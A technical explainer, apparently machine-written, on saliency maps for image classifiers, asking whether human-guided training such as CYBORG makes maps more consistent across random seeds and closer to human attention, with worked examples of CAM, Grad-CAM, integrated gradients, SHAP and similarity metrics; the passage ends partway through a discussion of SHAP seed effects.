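# Does human-guided training make neural networks' saliency maps more consistent across runs and closer to human attention?

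## Saliency maps, random seeds and human-guided training

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input, usually an image, that shows how much each part appears to matter to a neural network's output. People use these maps to check what a classifier bases its decisions on. If a network flags a chest X-ray as abnormal, for example, a radiologist wants to know whether the result depended on the lungs or on a marker in the corner of the film. These checks are less reliable because networks trained on the same data with only the random seed changed often produce different maps for the same image, and because the maps often highlight areas that people ignore when they judge that image.

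Human-guided training is meant to make saliency maps more consistent across independent training runs and closer to human attention. Ordinary training penalises a network only for wrong class labels. Human-guided training also penalises it when its saliency map departs from a human map, a heatmap of where people looked, clicked or drew. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2023) at the University of Notre Dame proposed one such method for detecting computer-generated faces. In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024) extended it to iris-scanner spoofs and chest X-rays, and claimed that human-guided training achieved both aims. Their evidence for greater consistency is visual. They print the average map from each of ten runs, and the ten human-guided maps look far more alike than the ten from ordinary training.

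If the saliency maps from ten runs are all very close to the human map, they must also be close to one another. But ten maps can also highlight the same region when no person would pick it. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares several kinds of vision network with eye-tracking data, measures similarity between models separately from similarity to people, because two models can match each other while both match people poorly. A gain in consistency might therefore come from giving every run the same target, whether or not a human drew it.

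### How a network's map is made

The method behind Boyd and colleagues' maps is class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced. It applies to convolutional networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids of perhaps 14 × 14 cells, each recording where one learned pattern occurs and how strongly. Global average pooling then reduces each feature map to its mean, and the final layer computes a class's score as a weighted sum of those means. CAM takes the same weights and applies them to the feature maps before pooling, cell by cell:

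M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … + wₙfₙ(x, y)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the feature maps, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights that connect them to the class. For example, a toy network might have two feature maps of four cells each and class weights of 2 and −1.

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | CAM | CAM, rescaled to 0–1 | Grad-CAM, rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
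| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Both feature maps have a mean of 1.5, so the class score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The four CAM cells also average 1.5. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, which changes only the scale.) CAM therefore shows exactly how much each cell of the last layer contributes to the score. It shows the contribution of individual pixels less exactly, because each cell draws on a large patch of the image.

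A network with several fully connected layers before its output has no such weights to reuse. Applying CAM to VGG-16, a widely used network of that kind, meant removing those layers and retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that this raised classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Their method, also called Grad-CAM, works without removing layers or retraining. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map, which is how fast the score would change if that cell changed, and uses the average of those gradients as the feature map's weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

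In a network that does end in global average pooling, every cell of a feature map affects the score equally, by the class weight divided by the number of cells. Averaging the gradients therefore gives the CAM weight divided by that number, and rescaling removes the division. Only the ReLU then separates the two methods. In the toy example, the bottom-left cell counts against the class. CAM keeps its negative value as the bottom of the scale, which raises the neutral top-right cell to 0.27, while Grad-CAM sets both cells to zero. The ReLU can matter a good deal in practice. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the error in locating objects on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Still, the three networks in the 2024 study, DenseNet-121, ResNet50 and Inception v3, all end in global average pooling, so CAM and Grad-CAM give nearly the same picture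 of them.

Other saliency methods work at the level of pixels. The oldest in common use, input gradients, comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, takes the absolute value, and keeps the largest value across the colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. These maps take little compute because they need only one backward pass, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns that they tend to be noisy.

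Gradients can also miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline (usually a black image for photographs) to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance travelled. On the path from x = 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, the whole change in output. The credits always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. Several proofs show that integrated gradients is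 the only method that satisfies a particular set of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, basing it on the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP reveals the input's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order of revealing them. An image has far too many orders to try them all, so in practice SHAP approximates the average. Sundararajan and colleagues use a small function to show that averaging over orders and integrating along a straight line can give different answers. The function returns the smaller of two values, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the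 first value, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six popular explanation methods on four real datasets and found that they often disagree about the same model, and that practitioners have no established way to resolve these disagreements. Comparisons between runs therefore have to use the same saliency method, and an improvement measured with CAM may not appear with SHAP.

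### What a random seed changes

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, the generator typically determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. If the network uses dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each training step, the generator also picks that subset. Changing the seed normally changes all of these together, so Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied them one at a time, training pools of 100 networks for each. Boyd and colleagues started every network from weights already trained on ImageNet, so their ten runs presumably shared most of their initial weights and differed in the order of the images and in any new layers the task required.

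Such small differences can lead training to different solutions because more than one solution can fit the class labels. In the toy example, suppose a second run ends with the same two feature maps but class weights of −1 and 2. Its score on this image is again 1.5, so the score doesn't distinguish the two networks. But its CAM cells are −4, 3, 6 and 1, so the map is now hottest at the bottom left, where the first network's was coldest.

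D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Held-out images normally come from the same source as the training images, so a network that relies on a shortcut can score as well as one that uses the intended evidence. They found that even training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce networks that encode different shortcuts. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, saw this in chest X-rays. Saliency maps from versions of one network trained under slightly different conditions differed partly over the lungs and heart and partly over the background.

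Consistency across runs also doesn't guarantee that a network relies on good evidence. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural fault in the data, where a misleading feature is so predictive that the most accurate network has to use it. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous. Every run on such data would probably learn to use the ink, so the maps could agree perfectly and still all highlight the wrong feature. The reason to involve people is that a human map can exclude the ink, which labels alone cannot do.

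### Where human maps come from

The studies of human-guided training use drawings, clicks or eye movements, and these do not record the same thing.

Drawn annotations record reasons that people can report. For the fake-face data, 363 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw pairs of faces, judged which was real or synthetic, and marked the regions that had decided their answer. The *Supplementary Material* (2023) to the first CYBORG paper shows the tool, with the worker's chosen regions highlighted in green. Each drawing is a binary mask, in which every pixel is either marked or unmarked. Boyd and colleagues kept only the drawings that went with correct answers and averaged them into one map per image, with values from 0 to 1. The more annotators marked a region, the higher its value. Even regions marked by a single annotator stayed in the map, because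 the team reasoned that different people may find different features useful.

Clicks come mainly from ClickMe, an online game whose data *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) used for training. Players mark the parts of a photograph that they judge most useful for recognising the object in it. Clicks are deliberate, like drawings, but they show what would identify a known object rather than explain a verdict.

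Eye tracking records where people look, even if they can't say why. The chest X-ray maps come from radiologists who examined scans and dictated reports as usual. To turn their gaze into a heatmap, Boyd and colleagues discarded fixations shorter than 150 milliseconds, placed a Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle on each remaining fixation, and summed the blobs, weighted by fixation duration. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* builds its maps in much the same way. Recording gaze takes no extra effort from the radiologist, but it also captures areas they checked and dismissed, so a bright area on the heatmap may be normal.

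### The guided loss and faithfulness

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Nearly all human-guided methods use a loss of the same general form:

total loss = label loss + λ × difference(network's map, human map)

The label loss is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The difference can be an average gap between corresponding cells or a similarity score turned into a penalty. The number λ sets how much this difference counts, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. CYBORG instead gives the two terms weights that add up to 1.

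In each training step, the network classifies a batch of images. For each image, the program computes a CAM, shrinks the human map to the same coarse grid and measures the difference between the two. Since CAM consists only of multiplications and additions, the program can trace this difference back through the network and adjust the weights to reduce it, as it does for classification errors. The human maps are needed only during training.

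The same form can be used with other kinds of network. *Co-Annotator* (2026) trains a vision transformer to diagnose eye disease, with an added term that compares its attention map with experts' fixations. *ChartGaze* (2025) adds a similar term to the language loss of a model that answers questions about charts. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) also fine-tunes a vision transformer on human fixations.

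A lower map term means that the map looks more like the human one, but the map may still not be faithful. In *Grad-CAM*, a short companion to the main Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) define faithfulness as a visualisation's ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". They tested this by occlusion, masking patches of the image and comparing how far the class score moved with how brightly the map marked each patch. The rank correlation was 0.261 for a high-resolution version of Grad-CAM and 0.168 for an older gradient method, so even the better map tracked the network's behaviour only loosely. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that under occlusion a score may drop simply because the network has never seen an image with a hole in it.

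A saliency map that is faithful to the network can differ from what people would attend to. Watson and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token that radiologists place in the picture. A faithful map would highlight the token, whereas radiologists would expect it to highlight the lungs, which would misrepresent how the network made its prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly object to scoring maps by their overlap with boxes that people draw around objects, since the surroundings sometimes contribute to the prediction, as a leaf does for a cabbage butterfly.

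Human-guided training makes this problem worse because it acts on the map directly. Each cell of a CAM draws on a wide patch of the image, so a network could in principle learn to place its activation over the region people marked while still using information from outside it. Under ordinary training, a match with human attention provides some information about what the network learned. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* notes that the network has never received any gaze data, so the match must have emerged from the labels. When the match is itself a training target, a high score mainly shows that the optimiser succeeded. Testing whether the decision now depends on the marked region requires changing the image, for example by covering that region and measuring how the class score changes.

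## How consistency and agreement are measured

Researchers measure consistency and agreement with similarity scores. A consistency score compares the saliency maps of two runs, and an agreement score compares a run's map with a human map. Viewing heatmaps side by side can show that one set of runs is more alike than another, but scores show by how much and can cover a whole test set of thousands of images. Both kinds of score have many formulas, and a map that does well on one can do badly on another.

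### Comparing runs with one another

Crum, Tinsley and colleagues (2023), in *Explain To Me*, turned the visual comparison of CYBORG runs into a number. For each architecture and type of training they trained ten networks, computed ten Grad-CAM maps for every test image, and compared the ten maps in pairs. Ten runs make 45 pairs. Their measure, S_stability, averages the similarity over the pairs and then over the images:

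S_stability = mean over images of [mean over pairs of runs of SSIM(map from run i, map from run j)]

SSIM, the structural similarity index, originally measured how visible the errors are in a distorted copy of a picture. Take two maps with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and covariance σ₁₂, which is large when both maps are bright in the same places. Then:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + ε₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + ε₁)] × [(2σ₁₂ + ε₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + ε₂)]

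The first fraction compares overall brightness and equals 1 when the two means are the same. The second compares the patterns and their contrast. The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ prevent division by near-zero values. If the two maps have the same mean and standard deviation, and the constants are negligible, SSIM equals the Pearson correlation. If one map is paler or has less contrast than the other, SSIM is closer to zero than the correlation, even when the bright areas coincide.

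Many programs compute SSIM in small windows and average the results. In a window where both maps are zero, only the constants in the formula remain, and the window scores a perfect 1. Two maps with small bright spots in different places can therefore get a fairly high SSIM from the empty background they share. Even so, Crum and colleagues report a large difference between the two kinds of training, with an SSIM of 0.392 for ordinary ResNets and 0.929 for human-guided ones.

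Apicella and colleagues used a cruder measure, the top-k overlap. It takes the k most important features in each map and computes the fraction that both maps share:

top-k overlap = (number of features in both top-k sets) / k

The two toy networks from the previous section had CAM values of 8, 0, −3, 1 and −4, 3, 6, 1. Their two highest cells are entirely different, so their top-2 overlap is 0. Their top-3 overlap is 2/3, which is slightly worse than chance, because two random choices of three cells out of four overlap by 3/4 on average. In general, the chance level is the fraction of features in the top-k set. Apicella and colleagues set k at 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features, so unrelated maps would overlap by about those percentages.

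They also limited the comparison to pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the image and were both within a small tolerance of the best accuracy in the pool, between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. A low overlap therefore can't come from comparing a good network with a poor one, or from comparing explanations of two different answers. But the measure loses a lot of information because it doesn't count the order within the top k or anything below it. It also doesn't account for distance, so if one run marks a thin line and another marks the same line one pixel to the left, the overlap can be zero.

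Watson and colleagues approached the problem differently. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, to tell which of two networks had produced a given map. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the two networks' maps are indistinguishable by this test. With M as its accuracy, consistency is:

C = 1 − mean over pairs of networks of 2 × |M − 0.5|

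An accuracy of 0.5 gives C = 1, and an accuracy of 1 gives C = 0. For small handwritten-digit classifiers that differed only in their seed, M was between 0.973 and 0.979. An accuracy of 0.975 gives C = 0.05.

They chose this measure because they thought cosine similarity and root mean square error would miss small but important changes. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions, but it required them to estimate those distributions first. Two standard significance tests returned p-values that rounded to zero for every pair of different networks. These values are strong evidence that the maps differ, but they don't show which architecture is more consistent.

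C is sensitive, but it doesn't measure how alike two maps look. If one network's maps are always very slightly brighter in one corner, the maps could correlate at 0.99 on every image, and the classifier could still identify the network every time, giving C = 0. C can also miss large differences, because the classifier receives one map at a time and never compares two maps of the same image. If network A highlights the left side of half the images and the right side of the rest, and network B does the reverse, the two collections of maps look the same overall, so C would be 1 even though the networks' maps differ on every image. The value of about 0.33 that Watson and colleagues found for chest X-rays therefore doesn't mean that the maps were a third alike, and it shouldn't be compared with an SSIM of 0.33.

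### Comparing a network with people

Human data come either as a heatmap or as a list of points where people looked. Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, SIM and KL divergence compare the network's heatmap with a human heatmap, while NSS and AUC-Judd compare it with the points. Most of these measures come from research on predicting eye movements. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) examines eight such measures in detail.

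Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two maps divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. It doesn't change if a whole map becomes brighter or its contrast increases. It penalises a bright area people ignored as much as a dark area they looked at.

Spearman correlation replaces every value with its rank before computing the same thing, so only the order of the pixels matters. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used it to compare the gradient maps of 84 networks with human maps from the ClickMe game. People don't agree perfectly with each other, so a raw correlation is hard to interpret. To get a reference point, they split the participants into two random halves, correlated the halves' maps, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average was 0.66. They then divided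 each network's correlation by that figure:

human alignment = (mean Spearman correlation with the human map) / 0.66

A raw correlation of 0.33 becomes 50% when divided by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from two halves of the players. A network could in principle score above 100%, although people often call the divisor a ceiling. Each half's map contains noise because the number of players is limited, so a network that reproduced the underlying human preference without that noise would match one half better than the other half does.

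Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the network's map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. An NSS of 0 is chance level, and an NSS of 1 means that the map's values at those points are, on average, one standard deviation above its mean.

AUC-Judd scores the map as a classifier of fixated and unfixated pixels. The score is the area under the curve that plots the share of fixations above each threshold against the share of unfixated pixels above it. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) gives an equivalent definition: the probability that the map assigns a higher value to a randomly chosen fixated location than to a randomly chosen unfixated one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

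SIM and KL divergence first rescale both maps so that their values add up to 1. With P as the network's map and Q as the human map, the formulas are:

SIM = Σ min(P, Q)

KL = Σ Q × log(Q / P)

SIM measures how much two maps overlap, from 0 to 1. Kümmerer and colleagues show that it equals 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between them. KL is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit, so lower is better. It grows very quickly when the network's map is close to zero somewhere people looked. In practice, adding a tiny constant keeps it finite.

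The following table applies these measures to a toy image with four cells, where people looked only at cell 1.

| Network's map, cells 1 to 4 | Pearson | NSS | AUC-Judd | SIM | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 by convention | 0 by convention | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 | 0.33 | 0.00 | very large |

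The second map puts only 40% of its weight on the right cell. Its AUC is still perfect because that cell ranks first, but its SIM is 0.40. The flat map contains no information about where people looked, yet it scores better on every measure than the map concentrated on a wrong cell. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* reports Pearson, NSS, AUC-Judd, KL and SIM together, which makes it harder to mistake a quirk of one formula for a real improvement.

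### How agreement and consistency are linked

The same four cells show how far the two properties can come apart. People again mark cell 1. Suppose that three runs all mark cell 2. Any two runs have a Pearson correlation of 1, so they are perfectly consistent, but each correlates with the human map at −1/3. Now suppose that the three runs mark cells 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Every pair of runs correlates at −1/3. The first run matches the human map perfectly and the other two score −1/3, so the mean agreement is 1/9. The inconsistent runs agree with people better on average than the consistent ones do. (SSIM gives the same values here if the constants are negligible, because all these maps have the same mean and standard deviation.)

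When agreement is high in every run, though, the runs can differ only slightly. The size of this effect follows from the definition of Pearson correlation. If we subtract each map's mean and rescale the result to a vector of length 1, the correlation between two maps is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of corresponding cells.

Let h be the human map in this form, and suppose that every run correlates with it at r. Run i's map can then be split into a part that follows the human map and a part, eᵢ, that is uncorrelated with it:

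map of run i = r × h + √(1 − r²) × eᵢ

Here eᵢ also has length 1. Taking the dot product of two runs' maps gives:

correlation between runs i and j = r² + (1 − r²) × (correlation between eᵢ and eⱼ)

If two runs' saliency maps each correlate with the human attention map at r, they must correlate with each other at 2r² − 1 or more, because the parts left after removing the human component can't correlate below −1. If those parts are unrelated from run to run, their correlation averages 0 and the runs correlate at r² on average.

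| Each run's correlation with the human map | Lowest possible correlation between two runs | Average if the remaining differences are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

Runs that agree closely with human attention must therefore be consistent with each other, but moderate agreement guarantees very little for any particular pair. The average correlation across many runs has a higher minimum, because ten maps can't all be opposites of each other. The average correlation between the remainders of N runs is at least −1/(N − 1). For ten runs that minimum is −1/9, so with r = 0.5 the average correlation between the maps themselves is at least about 0.17.

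The formula also helps to interpret a gain in consistency. Suppose that each run correlates with people at 0.5 but the runs correlate with one another at 0.8. The shared human part accounts for only 0.25 of that 0.8. Removing it leaves a partial correlation between the runs of (0.8 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.73, so the runs have a great deal in common that isn't in the human map. They might share a real feature that people overlook, a shortcut in the data, or a tendency to highlight the middle of the image. Anyone with the maps could compute the partial correlation for each image.

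This argument applies to Pearson correlation. An SSIM of 0.81 doesn't imply the same thing, because SSIM also depends on brightness, contrast and the windows used to compute it. The three runs that all marked cell 2 show that the reverse inference fails for all of the measures.

### Why a high score can mislead

People tend to look near the middle of photographs, partly because photographers put the subject there. A fixed blob in the centre can therefore match where people look quite well without using the image. Bylinskii and colleagues tested this by scoring simple predictors on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds. For the top row, they estimated how well the gaze of one very large group of people would predict that of another.

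| Predictor | Pearson | NSS | AUC-Judd | Shuffled AUC | SIM | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large group of people | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One person | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 6.19 |
| Central blob | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Human map of a different image | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 6.12 |
| Flat map | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.09 |

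The blob scores nearly as well as a real person on AUC-Judd, and better on SIM and KL. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) notes that some models of eye movements greatly increased their AUC just by giving more weight to the centre or cutting off the borders.

One remedy is shuffled AUC, which replaces the random unfixated locations with places where people looked in other images. Those places are also mostly central, so the score of a central blob drops to about 0.5. *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction* (2025) includes shuffled AUC for this reason. But Bylinskii and colleagues point out that it overcorrects, because a map that correctly highlights an important object in the middle of an image can score no better than chance. They suggest information gain as a more direct comparison. It measures,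 in bits, how much better a map predicts the fixations than a central baseline does.

A simpler check is to use the average human map for every image and score it as if it were a network's output. Fel and colleagues did this with the ClickMe data, and only 42 of their 84 networks matched people better than the average map did. The check matters even more for the fake-face experiments, because their training images are upright, centrally cropped faces. The eyes and mouth are in nearly the same place each time, so an average human map probably fits most of them well.

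Smooth maps also have an advantage unrelated to how well they locate attention. In the table, one person's fixations have a KL of 6.19, far worse than the 2.09 of a flat map. The person's map is nearly zero in most places, including some where the other 38 people looked, and KL penalizes each of those misses heavily. Bylinskii and colleagues showed the same effect by deleting a random quarter of the brighter pixels from the correct human map. The Pearson correlation fell only from 1 to 0.85, but KL rose to 2.55, worse than the flat map. Grad-CAM is vulnerable to this problem because its ReLU sets every negative cell to exactly zero.

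Blur alone can change a score. SIM reaches its maximum only when the network's map is as blurred as the human one, and it falls off sharply on either side. Kümmerer and colleagues proved that no single map would be best on all the measures, even if a researcher knew exactly how likely people were to look at every pixel. The best map for NSS is that probability distribution. For KL, and to a close approximation for Pearson correlation, it is the distribution blurred in the same way as the human data. For shuffled AUC, it is the distribution divided by the general tendency to look at the centre. So if human-guided training makes maps blurrier, some scores will rise even if the maps don't move towards the places people chose. Blurring both networks' maps to the same degree before scoring them would remove much of this effect.

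A statistical test that treated the pixels of a Grad-CAM map as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. In the DenseNet and ResNet networks that Crum and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer is a 7 × 7 grid, so each map contains only 49 numbers. Software then stretches the map to 224 × 224 pixels for viewing, which produces 50,176 pixels but adds no information. For this reason, Crum and colleagues computed a different measure, the entropy of the maps, on the original grid.

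Each cell of that grid covers 32 × 32 pixels. If one run relies on an eyelid and another on the reflection in the pupil, both may highlight the same cell and look consistent, though finer maps might separate them. Grid size also varies between architectures. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, got 14 × 14 maps from VGG16 and 7 × 7 maps from ResNet-50, and the coarser maps spilled over the edges of objects. Two architectures can therefore score differently because of their grid sizes.

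The CYBORG team's pictures show one average map per run, but two runs can have identical average maps and still disagree about every image, as networks A and B do above. S_stability avoids this problem by comparing maps image by image before averaging, but it can still hide a split among the runs. Suppose five of the ten runs produce one map and the other five produce an unrelated one. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 match perfectly and 25 score about 0, for a mean of 0.44. Ten runs that all moderately resemble each other could have the same mean. The difference matters to someone who retrains the network, because in the first case the new map has an even chance of being completely different from the old one.

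Average gains in agreement have a similar weakness, because images differ in how much room they leave for improvement. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* therefore plots every image separately and also computes a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (correlation after training − correlation before) / (1 − correlation before)

A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half of the remaining gap to 1, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 closes only an eighth. The study also measures how much the human annotators agree with one another on each image, because a low score is less meaningful when people look at different parts of the image.

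The most serious problem for S_stability is a network that gives the same map for every image. If ten runs all learned to highlight one fixed oval, S_stability would be a perfect 1. If the oval resembled the average human map, agreement would also be fairly high. Human-guided training could plausibly lead networks to do this, because giving a fixed map near the human average is an easy way to reduce the map term of the loss.

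The way to detect this is to compare maps of different images. Take the map of one image from run i and the map of another image from run j, compute their similarity, and average over many such pairs. Then subtract:

image-specific consistency = (mean similarity between runs for the same image) − (mean similarity between runs for different images)

If the runs have learned only the fixed oval, both terms are 1 and the difference is 0. If instead every run in the four-cell example marks cell 1 for one image and cell 2 for another, the first term is still 1 but the second is −1/3, so the difference is 4/3. S_stability contains only the first term, so it gives both sets of runs the same perfect score.

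Two published tests are similar to this check. Li and colleagues compare the maps a method produces for a network's most likely and least likely classes on the same image. The correlation should be near zero or negative, though they note that passing this test doesn't prove a method is good. Crum and colleagues shift, flip or rotate an image, compute a new map, reverse the transformation on that map, and compare it with the original. If the map stayed the same when the image changed, the reversal would move it out of place. But a broad, roughly symmetrical blob in the centre would hardly change under a flip or rotation, so this test could miss the pattern that centre bias encourages.

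The same subtraction works for agreement if each network map is also scored against human maps of other images. Maps of different images can legitimately be similar, particularly for faces, where people often look at the same features. A high different-image score is therefore not a fault in itself, but the same-image score must exceed it before the maps can be attributed to what is in a particular face.

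## How much maps change when only the seed changes

Under ordinary training, changing only the random seed can greatly change a network's saliency maps while its accuracy stays almost the same. This happened in experiments on digits, chest X-rays, tabular data and text. But the saliency method can cause part of the variation, and some measures exaggerate small differences, so it is harder to tell how much the networks themselves change.

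### Digits and chest X-rays

Watson and colleagues used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and MIMIC-CXR, a set of 377,110 chest X-rays. They kept only the 77,483 X-rays labeled as showing or not showing edema, a build-up of fluid; 47.2% of these showed it. They retrained each type of model several times on the same images, changing the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate. Changing the dropout rate alters a training setting as well as the randomness, so it isn't purely a seed effect. They then computed maps with SHAP or integrated gradients and measured their consistency with C, which is 1 when a simple classifier can't distinguish two networks' maps and 0 when it always can.

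| Model | Data | Saliency method | Consistency (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | SHAP | 0.22 |
| Fully connected network | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 |
| Network with two convolutional layers | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 |
| Network with one convolutional layer | Digits | SHAP | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 0 |
| Network with two convolutional layers | Digits | Integrated gradients | 0 |
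| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | X-rays | SHAP | 0.34 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.17 |

Watson and colleagues summarise these results by comparing a consistency of about 33% for deep networks on X-rays with 94% for support vector machines, an older kind of model, on digits. On digits alone the gap is wider, with single networks scoring between 0 and 7%. The X-ray figure comes from changing only the seed, and it means that the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time. It rests on only a handful of retrained networks.

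The ResNet18s all classified about 99.4% of the digits correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, yet their consistency was zero. Larger networks were no more consistent than small ones, and changing the seed, the image order or the dropout rate gave similar results. Watson and colleagues also tried a network whose first layer could learn only Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges much as early human vision does, but its consistency was also zero.

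The support vector machine probably scored so high because its training problem has a single best solution, which any seed should reach, whereas a deep network's training problem has many good solutions. The high score therefore shows only that retraining barely changes the model.

### Separating the network from the saliency method

Watson and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the networks, not from SHAP or integrated gradients. They scored the quality of each map by how well it predicted changes in the output and by how much it changed when the input changed slightly. Neither score was closely related to consistency, with correlations of 0.4 and −0.3. They reason that if the maps are faithful to their networks, only the networks can be causing the differences. But they assume much of what they want to prove, because a saliency method could have the same average error on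 every network and still make different errors on each.

They also compared the hidden layers of networks trained with different seeds. The final layers were very similar, but the convolutional layers had little in common. The difference in convolutional layers can't by itself explain why the maps differ, because integrated gradients depends only on how a network's output responds to its input. Two networks that gave the same output for every possible input would get identical maps, whatever their hidden layers contained. The same is true of SHAP when it treats the network as a black box. The outputs must therefore differ on some inputs, and they may well differ on the artificial ones that these methods create, such as a digit with half its pixels replaced or faded almost to black. Training constrains the outputs only on ordinary digits, so networks that agree on those can still disagree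 on altered ones.

The table contains better evidence, which makes it very likely that the maps differ because the networks do. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline involves no random sampling, so it gives the same map each time for the same network, yet its consistency on digits was zero. SHAP usually does involve sampling, but it scored 0.94 on the support vector machine, so sampling doesn't necessarily make its maps easy to tell apart.

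These results don't show that the differences are large, because a classifier can combine many small differences. Suppose that two networks produce the same maps except in 400 pixels, where the second network's values are shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, always in the same direction for a given pixel. A classifier that saw only one of those pixels would identify the right network 54% of the time. If the pixels vary independently, using all 400 raises its accuracy to about 98%, which gives a C of about 0.05, close to what Watson and colleagues found for their small digit networks. Yet the two networks' maps of the same image would correlate at about 0.98 across those pixels, and most people would call them identical. Neighbouring pixels in real maps aren't independent, so the figures would differ.

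The classifier's reported accuracy may also be too high. Watson and colleagues describe it as training accuracy, averaged over ten-fold cross-validation. If they measured it on the same maps they used to fit the classifier, it could partly reflect memorisation of individual maps, since the classifier has a separate weight for every pixel. Their check, in which the classifier compared a network with itself and scored exactly 0.5 as it should, couldn't have exposed memorisation. Every map appeared once under each label, so no classifier could have scored above 0.5.

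To find out how much SHAP itself contributes to the variation, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, changed two seeds one at a time. One seed controlled the model's training. The other controlled SHAP's background sample, the data rows from which SHAP takes substitute values for features it hasn't yet included. They tested five types of model on four tabular datasets about credit, income and diabetes, using background samples of 100 rows.

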